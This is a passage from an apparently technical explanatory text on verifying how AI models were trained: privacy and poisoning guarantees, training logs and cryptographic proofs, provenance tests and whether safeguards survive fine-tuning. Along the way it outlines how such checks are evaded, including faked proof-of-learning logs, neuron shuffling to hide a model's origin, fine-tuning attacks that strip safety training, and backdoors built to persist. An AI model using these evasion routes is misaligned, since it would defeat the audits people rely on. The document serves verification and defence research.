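Suppose a developer tries two settings and chooses the first only because Ann's record tipped a close comparison. When Ann asks for her record to be deleted, the unlearning algorithm adjusts the weights but keeps the first setting. Repeating the whole process without her record would have led to the second setting and quite different weights. Her record therefore still influences the model through the choice of setting, even if the algorithm adjusted the weights perfectly. The guarantee has to cover model selection as well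 as training.

Deletion requests can carry information too. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2023) shows that complete retraining may not protect a deleted record if people decide what to delete after seeing a published model. For example, a model might reveal something embarrassing about Ann, leading twenty of her colleagues to withdraw their data before Ann withdraws hers. A model retrained without any of their records is not trained on Ann's, but the absence of her colleagues' records still reflects what hers contained. The procedure in this case includes the earlier release and people's reactions to it.

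### Bounding every model that poisoned data could produce

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probabilities of different outcomes. A poisoning certificate gives a stricter guarantee that the weights will end up inside a known region, whatever an attacker does to a stated number of training records. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues compute such regions by propagating bounds through training, much as a verifier propagates them through a network. Each step starts with a range for every weight and ends with a new range that covers all the values the weight could take under any permitted change to the batch.

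The one-weight example from the discussion of forging is simple enough to certify by hand. Each step moves w halfway towards the average of its batch. Suppose w starts at 2, every batch contains the values 0, 0, 4 and 4, and all records must lie between 0 and 4. Without an attack the average is always 2, so w stays at 2. An attacker who can change one record in each batch can move the average anywhere from 1 to 3:

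| After step | Smallest possible w | Largest possible w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 1.125 | 2.875 |
| n | 1 + 2⁻ⁿ | 3 − 2⁻ⁿ |

If an attacker can change only one record per batch, the weight never reaches 3, however long training lasts. The output of the toy network f(x) = 3 − ReLU(w · x) therefore stays above 0 for every model that the attacker could produce, and the certificate holds. An attacker who can change two records per batch can raise the average to 4, which moves w to 3 in a single step and breaks the specification, so the certificate fails.

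This claim involves no probability, because it covers every permitted version of the data. But the calculation assumes particular starting weights and a particular order of batches, so a new seed requires a new calculation. The approach also covers deletion if removing a record is a permitted change. The region then contains every model that could result from deleting records and retraining with the same seed.

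Intervals tend to become too wide over long calculations, as they did for the two-neuron network g, and training a real model can take many thousands of steps, each depending on the one before. Useful certificates are therefore much harder to obtain for large networks than for small ones. They also depend on an assumption about the attacker. If the developer certifies against 10 poisoned records and the attacker planted 11, the certificate is still mathematically correct but does not apply.

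### What repeated runs can show

For most properties of large models there is no such proof, so evidence about the procedure has to come from running it. Suppose a developer trains n models independently and all of them pass some test. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

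| Runs, all passing | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | about 5% |
| 299 | about 1% |

For large n the limit is roughly 3/n. A single failure raises the number of runs needed to show a failure rate below 5% from 59 to 93.

A full-scale training run for a frontier model is so expensive that a developer normally does it once. At 95% confidence, one successful run rules out only failure rates above 95%. Even if the developer then tests the model on a million prompts, the sample is still one training run, so the tests don't measure how much a second run would differ.

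Developers also have other evidence, mostly from smaller models. Using it requires assuming that the failure rate doesn't rise with size, which the two PolyPythias outliers give some reason to doubt. The 40 runs at the four smaller sizes had no outliers, and on their own would have put the 95% upper limit on the average failure rate at about 7%. Both outliers were among the ten largest models, which would have only about a 4% chance of happening if size made no difference. This is weak evidence that the failure rate rises with size, since nobody had predicted the pattern in advance.

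Repeating only the fine-tuning is more practical because it costs far less than the main training. A developer could fine-tune one base checkpoint 59 times with different seeds and, if every copy passed, claim a failure rate below 5% for that fine-tuning procedure applied to that checkpoint. The claim would not extend to a new base model.

Few studies of safety behaviour use close to 59 runs. Fraser and colleagues used five seeds for each setup. If a sixth run differs from the first five only in its random seed, it has a one-in-six chance of being worse than all of them, so even the worst of the five results is a poor upper limit on how badly a model trained with the same recipe might behave.

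Single-run results also understate the uncertainty about a training procedure, because their error bars usually reflect only sampling variance. If the variance between training runs is twice the sampling variance, as in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the total variance is three times the sampling variance, and the error bar for the procedure should be about 1.7 times as wide as usual.

The runs also have to vary in the ways that the claim covers. If 299 runs use the same dataset and differ only in their seeds, they support a claim about seeds. If an attacker had planted a backdoor in that dataset and the tests didn't include its trigger, all 299 models could contain the backdoor and still pass.

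Selecting among training runs changes the procedure and can improve it. Suppose a recipe fails 20% of the time and a test catches every failure. A developer who trains ten models and releases one that passes will have nothing to release only if all ten fail, which happens about once in ten million attempts. This procedure is far safer than the recipe alone, but it gives no protection against failures that the test can't detect.

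### From one recipe to a family

A claim about a model family is harder to support because the limit has to hold for every member. Suppose all 50 PolyPythias runs, ten at each of five sizes, had passed some safety test. Pooling them would put the average failure rate across the sizes below about 6%, with 95% confidence. That average could be low even if one size had a much higher failure rate than the others. With only ten runs per size, the limit for any particular size would be 26%.

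A developer would need about 90 successful runs at each size, or 450 in total, to show that the failure rate is below 5% at all five sizes, with 95% confidence in the whole statement. Each size needs more than 59 runs because any of the five limits could be wrong, so each limit needs 99% confidence.

Even 450 runs would cover only the model sizes used in those runs. PolyPythias stops at 410 million weights, and no number of runs at or below that size can put an upper bound on the failure rate of a model with 400 billion weights without an assumption about how failures change with scale.

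A proof can sometimes cover models that the procedure has not yet produced. The standard proof for differentially private training depends on the cap on each record's influence and the amount of noise added, so it works for any number of weights. A developer can therefore calculate the privacy bound ε before training a model of a new size. No one has found a comparable proof for a behaviour such as refusing unsafe requests.

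## Proving that given weights came from a given procedure or ancestor

Suppose a hospital downloads a model whose developer advertises differential privacy with ε = 2. The developer's proof is about a training procedure, and the hospital can't tell from the file alone which procedure made it, as the earlier example with w = 2.5 showed. The hospital can't rely on the proof unless it has evidence that the private procedure made this file. It would need the same kind of evidence to rely on a failure rate measured over 299 training runs or a certificate against poisoned data.

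The weakest evidence is a signed provenance record, which requires trusting the developer. Training inside an enclave would require trusting the chip maker instead.

### Training logs that a checker partly re-runs

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed a training log that lets someone else repeat parts of the run, mainly to help settle ownership disputes. Someone who steals the final weights doesn't have the log, and Jia and colleagues argued that faking one would take at least as much computation as training the model.

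The log contains the weights at regular intervals, a list of the records in each batch, hashes of those records, and settings such as the size of each update. The developer encrypts the log for the checker, signs it and can publish it with a timestamp. The checker then takes four steps:

1. Test whether the starting weights look like random draws from the stated distribution.
2. Measure how far the weights moved between each saved checkpoint and the next.
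3. For each pass through the data, pick the few largest moves and repeat the training that supposedly produced them.
4. Accept the log if every repeated stretch ends within a distance δ of the saved checkpoint.

The tolerance δ allows for rounding differences between machines. The checker focuses on large changes in the weights because honest training usually proceeds gradually, while someone faking a training history for stolen weights tends to need a sudden jump.

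A fine-tuned model doesn't start from random weights, so its log has to come with its parent's log, and so on back to a random start. The chance of wrongly rejecting honest logs grows with the length of this chain. If one honest log passes 95% of the time, a chain of five honest logs passes only 77% of the time.

In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues, a team that included most of the people who proposed proof-of-learning, showed how to fake logs with little computation. In one attack, the cheat includes a few large, genuine updates, so the checker chooses those to repeat and never examines the false ones. Another exploits the fixed tolerance δ, which can be loose enough at some points in training to let false steps through. A tolerance that scales with the size of each update stopped every attack known at the time, but Fang and colleagues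 concluded that nobody could prove such a check secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed an attack-resistant version of proof-of-learning as future work.

A checker can avoid the first attack by choosing segments at random after the developer has committed to the log. Suppose the log has 10,000 segments and the checker repeats 100 of them, or 1% of the original training. If only one segment is false, the checker has a 1% chance of catching it. If fifty are false, the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 40%, and it reaches 95% only when about 300 are false. Random checks are therefore likely to expose a developer who faked 3% of the run, but they would probably miss one who added harmful data to a single segment. To have a 95% chance of catching one false segment, the checker would have to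 repeat 95% of the training.

### Tying the log to the data

Proof-of-learning is meant to stop people who want to avoid the cost of training. A developer who trained on forbidden data might spend far more than that to hide the fact. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents a protocol for this case, called proof-of-training-data.

Their protocol makes the random seed depend on the dataset. The developer hashes every record, then hashes the results together with a number they choose. The final hash determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one bit of one record completely changes both. This blocks the kind of forging that Thudi and colleagues described, because the developer can no longer choose which records go into each batch.

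The checker also tests for memorization. Choi and colleagues found that a language model fits its most recent training data unusually well compared with text it wasn't trained on, and that this advantage fades as training continues. If the log is accurate, the advantage for each segment's data should peak at the checkpoint right after that segment. Testing 1% of the records in every segment and checking the data order adds about 1.3% to the training computation. The checker can then reserve compute-intensive re-runs for segments that look suspicious.

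Choi and colleagues simulated four kinds of cheating on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, trained for 18 segments of 1,000 steps:

| What the developer does | Result of the memory test | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Joins the start of one run to the end of another | The model doesn't remember the earlier data | A jump in the weights |
| Invents checkpoints by averaging two real ones | No peak where there should be one | None needed |
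| Skips 5% or more of a segment's data | Fewer records show the advantage | Repeating the segment gives different weights |
| Adds undeclared data to a segment | Nothing unusual | The weights move further than usual, and repeating the segment gives different weights |

Undeclared data is the hardest to detect, because the checker can't test whether the model memorized records they don't know about. Repeating the affected segment of training exposed additions as small as 5% when the added data was code and the declared data was web text. But a modest addition to a few segments may not stand out enough for the checker to repeat them. Choi and colleagues say their method therefore can't yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors.

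The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of the training data itself and nobody can hash that data in advance. Developers now routinely finish training language models this way, so the log would end before training produces the weights that people use. The checker also has to see the developer's data, weights and code.

### Re-running with identical arithmetic

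Honest re-runs usually don't match exactly, even with the same seed and data, so the checker has to set δ above zero, which leaves some room for cheating. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example of a calculation that returns 0 on one type of NVIDIA GPU and 0.0020 on another.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to remove these differences. The developer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer, which usually eliminates the small differences between machines. Rounding fails when two machines' results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Rounded to one decimal place, for example, 0.2501 becomes 0.3 but 0.2499 becomes 0.2. The developer therefore records whether each borderline result was rounded up or down, and the auditor rounds the same way.

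Both sides hash their checkpoints and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree. If the two top hashes match, every checkpoint matches. If they differ, a binary search finds the first checkpoint where the runs diverged, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge can then settle the dispute by repeating only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it, so a dishonest auditor can't win with a false accusation.

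The method gave identical weights on three types of GPU, both for an image classifier trained from scratch and for a fine-tuned GPT-2. Auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as ordinary training. The rounding records for GPT-2 used about 20 MB per step, compared with 2.78 GB for the log that proof-of-learning would need.

The client needs at least one honest auditor, who has to see the weights and the data. A dishonest developer also has some freedom to choose what goes in the rounding records. In the GPT-2 experiment, the auditor typically copied about 20 borderline decisions per step, and 20 choices allow about a million different outcomes. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant a chosen backdoor, because rounding changes the final model less than shuffling the training data does, which seems plausible but which they haven't proved.

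Exact re-runs now work for much larger models. *ReplayAudit* (2026) checks fine-tuning that a client has paid a service to do. It repeated 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every result matched bit for bit. It raised no false alarms on 15,000 logs of honest runs. With the check on the base model's identity removed, a service could substitute a different base model without detection.

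*OPEN-1B* (2026) extends exact reproduction to a language model's entire main training run. Its developers published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so anyone can repeat any step on an ordinary computer. But the matrix multiplications that make up most of the training computation ran several times slower than usual, and the library that makes the arithmetic reproducible is proprietary. Most frontier developers also keep their data secret, so outsiders couldn't check their models this way.

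### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Zero-knowledge proofs can keep the data and weights private without a trusted auditor. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduced a system called Kaizen. The developer publishes commitments to a dataset and a set of weights, then proves that gradient descent on that dataset produced those weights. If the usual cryptographic assumptions hold, a cheating developer has only a negligible chance of proving a false statement.

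Each training step becomes a list of equations, much as in a proof of a model's output, but the list must also cover the calculation of the weight update. Kaizen combines the proofs of these steps as training proceeds, so the final proof stays small however many steps there are.

Speed is the main obstacle. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares several systems and reports that Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove each step for an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. At that rate, proving a run of 18,000 steps, as in Choi and colleagues' experiment, would take 184 days. The GPT-2 model in that experiment had twelve times as many weights as the classifier.

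Confidential-DPproof, another system from 2024, is closest to what the hospital needs, because it proves that training followed a differentially private procedure. According to Liang and colleagues, it took about 100 hours for a simple classifier with 41,000 weights. The auditor has to stay online throughout and has no proof to pass on afterwards, so the hospital would have to do the audit itself or trust whoever did.

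A third system, ZkAudit, lets the developer prove the training first and answer questions about it later. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that an auditor can choose any calculation on the committed data or weights, and that the developer returns the result with a proof.

Two newer systems for language models, described in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) and *VeriLoRA* (2025), save work by leaving the base model unchanged and proving only the training of a small adapter. In the first paper, proving 10,000 training steps with the smaller of two adapters would take about 47 hours, and a laptop could check the final proof in under a fifth of a second. Neither system shows where the base model came from.

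| System | What the proof covers | Weights | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit | Training steps | 3.5 million | 328 seconds per step | 9 kB per step |
| Kaizen | Training steps | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per step | 1.63 MB |
| Confidential-DPproof | Differentially private training | 41,000 | 100 hours | No reusable proof |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Adapter training | Adapter only | 17–31 seconds per step | 4.1 MB |
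| zkLLMPoT | One evaluation of the finished model | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 seconds | 17–20 MB |

The last row is easy to misread because "PoT" stands for "proof of training". The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. Committing first stops the developer from tuning the model to the test, but the proof is only about those weights and would be equally valid if the developer had stolen them. Liang and colleagues warn against reading it as a guarantee of provenance. Their times for a complete proof are estimates, because they timed the parts of the calculation separately on synthetic data and added up the results.

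Among the systems compared, the largest model with proofs of full training steps has 10.1 million weights. Today's large language models have thousands of times as many.

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, prove that the finished model is close to the best possible one for the committed data, so they don't have to prove each training step. The method works for simple models with a single best solution but not for neural networks in general.

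*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that these proofs hide the data and weights but not the training method, because the checker has to know which method the proof is about. Many companies treat their training methods as trade secrets.

### What a correct run leaves open

A proof that a committed dataset produced some weights doesn't show that the dataset was harmless. If an attacker planted a backdoor in the data before the developer committed to it, correct training would put the backdoor into the model, and the proof would still be valid. A zero-knowledge proof can make the problem harder to notice, because outsiders never see the data.

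The developer may also have trained on other data first. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a company that trains on privately scraped data, then continues on an approved dataset. A proof that covers only the second stage would be correct but misleading. To rule this out, the proof has to start from weights that nobody could have trained, such as those generated from a public seed.

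Even a complete and honest run may be atypical. The earlier toy procedure picks w = 2 in 99 runs out of 100 and w = 4, which violates the specification, in the remaining one. A malicious developer can repeat the procedure until it picks w = 4, which takes 100 attempts on average, and then truthfully prove that the procedure produced that file. The 1% failure rate is correct for the procedure, but the recipient can't use it to judge a file that someone selected because it failed.

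To prevent this, the checker could contribute to the seed after the developer commits to the data, and allow only one run. Choi and colleagues' protocol instead deliberately lets the developer choose part of the seed, so that they can experiment with several runs. The danger is greatest for short fine-tuning runs, which take little enough compute to repeat 100 times.

### Testing whether two models share an ancestor

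Often someone suspects that one model came from another but has no log or proof. If both sets of weights are available, a statistical test can provide strong evidence. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a test that calculates how unlikely the models' similarity would be if they had started from independent random weights.

The calculation uses the fact that the neurons in a layer can be reordered without changing what the network computes. If two models started independently, neuron 17 in one should be no more like neuron 17 in the other than like any other neuron in that layer, so shuffling one model's neurons should not change the pair's similarity on average. But if one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, most neurons will still be in their original places, and shuffling will destroy the similarity.

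A simple version of the test makes 99 shuffled copies of one model and compares each with the other model. If the original pair is more similar than all 99 shuffled pairs, the p-value is 1/100, meaning that independent models would give such an extreme result at most 1% of the time. The p-value is exact, provided that the training method treats all neurons in a layer alike. It doesn't depend on the training data, so two models trained on identical data from different seeds count as independent.

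The paper applied its tests to all 210 pairs among 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair, including those with extensively fine-tuned models. At the usual 5% threshold, this many tests would produce about ten false alarms even if no models were related. Keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% requires a p-value threshold of about 1/4,200 for each pair, which in the simple version means making about 4,200 shuffled copies.

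Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this simple test by shuffling the neurons before release, so they no longer line up with the parent's. The paper proposes another test that first matches neurons that respond similarly. It also works when the architecture has changed, and it can identify which parts of two models are related. Unlike the simple test, it doesn't give exact p-values, although in the experiments its results behaved as if they were exact.

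A positive result from either test shows that two models share an origin, but not which came first or whether both came from a third. Settling those questions requires dated records. A model distilled from another, meaning trained from random weights on the other's answers, counts as independent under the tests' definition, even though it may have inherited much of the other's behaviour.

### When only the answers are available

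Without the weights, a tester can only compare outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) measured how similar a suspect model's outputs were to those of its possible parent, then checked whether unrelated models were equally similar. The second step is essential, since language models often give the same answer simply because it's the obvious one.

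In tests on more than 600 models with between 30 million and 4 billion weights, 90–95% of the models the method flagged were derived from the suspected parent. The method found 80–90% of all the derived models.

The method's false alarms would matter more in a large search. Suppose that half the models in a benchmark are derived, that the method finds 85% of them, and that 90% of the models it flags are correct. It then wrongly flags about 9% of unrelated models. If a regulator used it to screen 1,000 models, of which only 10 were derived, it would flag 8 or 9 of those and about 93 unrelated ones. A flag would therefore be a reason to investigate but poor evidence of derivation on its own.

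These tests are also easier to evade than tests of weights. *Stemma* (2026) needs detailed scores from the original model but only ordinary text from the suspect. It explicitly assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect to detect the test questions or change its answers. A company hiding a breach of licence terms has reason to do both, so a negative result is weak evidence that a model is independent. A positive result is more informative, but it doesn't show how the weights have changed since the two models diverged.

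## Which properties pass to a model's descendants

Knowing that one model descends from another is useful only if something known about the ancestor still holds for the descendant. Nobody can check every descendant of a released model, because most of them don't exist yet. The standard way to cover them all is mathematical induction, which needs two facts:

1. The original checkpoint has the property.
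2. Whenever a model in the lineage has the property, it still has it after any permitted update.

Suppose φ(θ₀) is true, and whenever φ(θ) is true, φ(θ + u) is also true for every permitted update u. Then every descendant has the property φ, however many updates separate it from θ₀. A property that satisfies the second condition is closed under updates.

The toy network f(x) = 3 − ReLU(w · x) meets its specification whenever w is below 3. Suppose each update moves w halfway towards the average of a batch, and every record is below 3. The average is then below 3, and so is the point halfway between it and any w below 3. If w starts below 3, the network therefore still meets its specification after any number of updates. The earlier rule that let each update move w by up to 0.5 fails condition 2, because w = 2.8 can become 3.3.

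A property that almost every update preserves can still be lost over a long lineage. If each update independently preserves it with 99% probability, the chance that 100 updates in a row preserve it is 37%.

A property can pass to a model's descendants without being visible in the weights, and some of the most durable properties are facts about how the weights were produced.

### Why differential privacy survives later changes

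Differential privacy passes to descendants under a very wide update class, which allows any change at all as long as nobody uses the original data again. The proof is short. Let A be the private training procedure and h any later processing, such as quantization or fine-tuning on other data. For any set S of final models, let T be the set of original weights that h turns into a member of S. The final model is in S exactly when the original weights are in T, so

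Pr[h(A(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[A(D) ∈ T]

≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ T] + δ

= e^ε · Pr[h(A(D′)) ∈ S] + δ

The middle step applies the original guarantee to T, and the last step uses the definition of T again. If h involves random choices, such as the order of the fine-tuning data, the inequality holds for each outcome of those choices and therefore for the average over outcomes.

The proof also covers hostile updates. An attacker who fine-tunes a model to make it recite its training data is applying some h, so the attack can't weaken the guarantee. The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't use the original data. If the fine-tuning data contains its own copy of Ann's record, the guarantee for the original dataset still holds, but it doesn't protect Ann against the second use.

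### What VaultGemma's guarantee covers

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with 1 billion weights that Google trained with differential privacy from the start and released for anyone to modify. Its privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The same bound covers every fine-tuned or quantized copy, whoever makes it, unless that person uses the pretraining data again.

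The guarantee protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may not match a person or a document. Google packed documents into sequences of that length, so several short documents can share one sequence and a long document can fill many. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate records under the guarantee.

Under a standard formula, ε grows to kε for a group of k records, and δ is multiplied by k · e^((k−1)ε). Text that appears in two sequences has an ε of 4, so its presence can make an outcome about 55 times as likely. For text in seven sequences, ε is 14 and δ is about 0.00013. Its presence can make an outcome about 1.2 million times as likely, which is almost no protection. A more detailed calculation might give a better bound. Google also sampled documents from most sources fewer than three times.

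The value of δ is tiny, but the dataset's 13 trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, and multiplying that number by δ gives 1.4. The definition alone would therefore allow a procedure that published one or two whole sequences in an average run. Google's method adds Gaussian noise, which doesn't normally fail in this all-or-nothing way, so the figure is more a weakness in the formal statement than a sign of a real leak.

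The guarantee also does not cover the tokenizer, which Google had built earlier without differential privacy. If an unusual name from the data had become its own token, anyone could read it in the vocabulary.

Google also tested for memorization by giving the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages and checking whether it continued with the next 50. It detected no exact or approximate copying, while every non-private Gemma model showed some. This test covers only the released weights, and fine-tuning might bring out text that it missed, but the proof also covers fine-tuned versions.

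Privacy on this scale makes a model less capable. VaultGemma correctly answered 11.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for an ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size and 6.0% for the largest GPT-2. *VaultGemma* reports that today's private models are about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

Many developers avoid that drawback by applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning. The guarantee then covers the fine-tuning data and passes to later versions, but it doesn't cover the data used to train the base model. If the base model has memorized a phone number, private fine-tuning doesn't remove it.

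### Using the same data again

Each further use of the data weakens the guarantee. The simplest rule is to add up ε and δ across every step that uses the data. If Google trained VaultGemma further on the same sequences with another private step of ε = 2, the total ε would be 4 and the total δ at least 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Five such steps in total would bring ε to 10, where the guarantee on its own means very little.

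Adding the ε values gives too pessimistic a bound when there are many small steps. For 100 steps with an ε of 0.1 each, addition gives 10, but a sharper theorem gives about 6.3 if δ increases by one in a million. A single fine-tuning run on the original data without the limits and noise that privacy requires leaves no useful bound.

The total ε also has to include models outside the lineage. Suppose a developer trains two models on the same data, each with ε = 2, and releases both. Someone who studies them together can learn as much as ε = 4 allows, even though neither model descends from the other. Anyone who promises a limit on ε therefore has to track the total across every model trained on the dataset and refuse any use of the data that would exceed the limit.

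### Data that a lineage never used

"No model in this lineage has trained on dataset D" is easy to prove by induction. The original checkpoint was not trained on D, and every permitted update excludes D, so no descendant has trained on it. The property still holds after quantization and any amount of fine-tuning on other data.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as excluding D. A later web crawl may contain the same documents at other addresses, or translations and summaries of them. Some developers also merge models by averaging their weights, in which case the claim holds only if neither parent's training history includes D. The original checkpoint also needs a training record that goes back to untrained weights.

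People who ask for such a promise usually also want the model to be unable to do something, such as reproduce a copyrighted character or explain how to make a weapon. Excluding D doesn't ensure that. The image model that drew SpongeBob had no pictures of him in its training data, and a descendant never trained on D can learn the same facts from another source.

### Properties built into the architecture

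Some properties hold for all possible weights because the architecture enforces them. If the toy network returned 0.1 whenever its calculation gave anything lower, it would compute

f(x) = max(0.1, 3 − ReLU(w · x))

Its output would then be above 0 for every w, and the proof would not depend on w. No fine-tuning could break the specification, even if an attacker chose the data.

The network could still become useless. With w = 4, it returns 0.1 for every x above 0.725, whatever the right answer is. The same trick works on the aircraft network, whose score for doing nothing must be below 1,500 in certain situations. Capping that score at 1,499 would satisfy the specification for any weights but wouldn't improve the network's steering. The original specification was useful partly because a badly trained network was likely to violate it.

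One architectural property of language models is unhelpful for safety. At each step the model computes a score for every token, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that are always above zero. In exact arithmetic, no choice of weights can make a given sentence impossible if the program samples from those probabilities. A strict ban on a sentence has to be part of the program that chooses the tokens.

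Anyone who has the weights can also change the architecture, for example by copying w into a network without the lower limit of 0.1, or by running a language model without the program that enforces the ban. A signed configuration file lets users detect the change but doesn't prevent it. These guarantees are most dependable when the developer keeps the weights and runs the only server, because updates to the weights then don't change the architecture.

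### What survives unrestricted updates

If people may change the weights in any way they like, no other property of the weights is safe:

1. Suppose a property of θ survives every possible update.
2. For any other weights θ′ in the same architecture, the update u = θ′ − θ turns θ into θ′.
3. So θ′ has the property too. Since θ′ could be any weights at all, every possible set of weights has it.

If a model's weights can be changed arbitrarily, its descendants are guaranteed to keep only the properties that the architecture guarantees. Refusing to help build weapons is not such a property if other weights in the same architecture would produce a model that helps. No training method can produce weights that stay safe under arbitrary changes. This argument does not apply to differential privacy and data exclusion, because they concern the history of the weights and allow only updates that avoid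 certain uses of data.

One objection is that replacing every weight creates a new model, even if it is saved in the same file. Someone with the data and hardware to train a dangerous model from scratch gains nothing by starting from a safe one. In practice, fine-tuning uses limited data and computation, and the developer of an open model mainly needs to know how much work the released weights would save an attacker.

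That objection is fair, but it changes the claim, because the developer now needs a lower limit on the effort required to break the property by updating the weights. For the toy network at w = 2, the smallest change that breaks it is exactly 1. Nobody can calculate the minimum effort for a large language model, so researchers try out attacks. A successful attack shows that the minimum is no higher than the effort the attacker used, but a failed attack doesn't show that it is higher, because a better attack may exist.

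### How much fine-tuning safeguards withstand

Most attacks have required little fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier methods for making models resistant to tampering and concluded that several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer could consistently undo them. Often the fine-tuning doesn't have to be intended as an attack, as Fraser and colleagues found with ordinary instruction data.

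*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. To check that harmless fine-tuning was still possible, its developers trained a protected Llama model with 8 billion weights on economics texts for two passes. They reported that the protection was compatible with this kind of editing. According to O'Brien and colleagues, two later groups found that TAR resisted fine-tuning attacks poorly and made models less fluent and less capable at unrelated tasks. These findings don't contradict the economics result, because that test used a low learning rate, which keeps each change to the weights small, and did not try to recover the dangerous knowledge.

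O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop models from learning that knowledge. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens after removing documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage and caused no visible loss of other abilities.

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text about the removed topics. Each attack took about 10,000 steps, or 17 hours on two H200 GPUs. For comparison, they protected other models with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes harmful text.

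| Safeguard | Later change | Tested budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | Fine-tuning on economics texts | Two passes, learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Compatible with the safeguard, according to its developers |
| Circuit breaking | Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles | Two passes, learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Safeguard quickly lost |
| Data filtering | Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles | Two passes, learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | No recovery of the removed knowledge |
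| Data filtering | Fine-tuning on the removed topics | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | Substantial resistance |
| Filtering and circuit breaking | Fine-tuning, plus a passage containing the answer in the prompt | One combined attack | Safeguards failed |

The two methods probably differ on Wikipedia articles because circuit breaking leaves the knowledge in the weights and blocks access to it, so fine-tuning only has to disturb the block. A filtered model has to learn the subject, and Wikipedia articles on other topics don't cover it.

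Filtering is the most encouraging result here, but the attack used only about one token for every 1,800 in pretraining, and the experiment doesn't show what ten times as many would do. Each model went through four attack runs, two that changed all the weights and two that trained adapters. A determined attacker could try many more settings and keep the best result.

The tests also measure knowledge indirectly, with multiple-choice questions. On the original set, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, which a search tool could supply. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but not when attackers also fine-tuned the model.

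These experiments can show that particular attacks, within a given budget, did not restore an ability. Because this is a measurement and not a proof, an untested attack might still succeed, even with a smaller budget. Results from different papers are also hard to compare because researchers choose different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a shared set of tests and reports results for nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models. Shared tests make comparisons fairer, but defenders can tune their methods to a known list of attacks.

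Quantization is easier to handle because people mostly use a few standard formats. A developer can produce the 8-bit and 4-bit versions before release and test each one, which replaces the lineage claim with a few artifact claims. Schnabl and colleagues' toxicity test at three levels of quantization was a small example. But someone who fine-tunes the model and then quantizes it creates an artifact that the developer never tested.

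Harmful properties can also persist. For example, an attacker can design a hidden backdoor to survive later gradient descent (*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, 2022).

### Models trained on another model's outputs

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. Under the definition of lineage used so far, the two are siblings if they started from the same base model, because no update turned the teacher's weights into the student's. If they started from different weights, they are unrelated. Yet the student can acquire the teacher's traits, even from text that seems unrelated to those traits.

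Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), they found that a teacher model with a preference for some animal can pass that preference to a student model through data from which researchers have removed every explicit reference to the animal. In a typical experiment, researchers tell the teacher to love owls and then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, fine-tune the student on the rest and ask it for its favourite animal.

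In the toy network, harmless data can pass a harmful property from teacher to student. Suppose a teacher has w = 3.2, so it violates the specification at x = 1. The teacher produces training examples only for x between 0 and 0.1, where its outputs are all at least 2.68. A filter for outputs of 0 or below finds none. But a student that learns to match these examples exactly ends up with w = 3.2 and returns −0.2 at x = 1.

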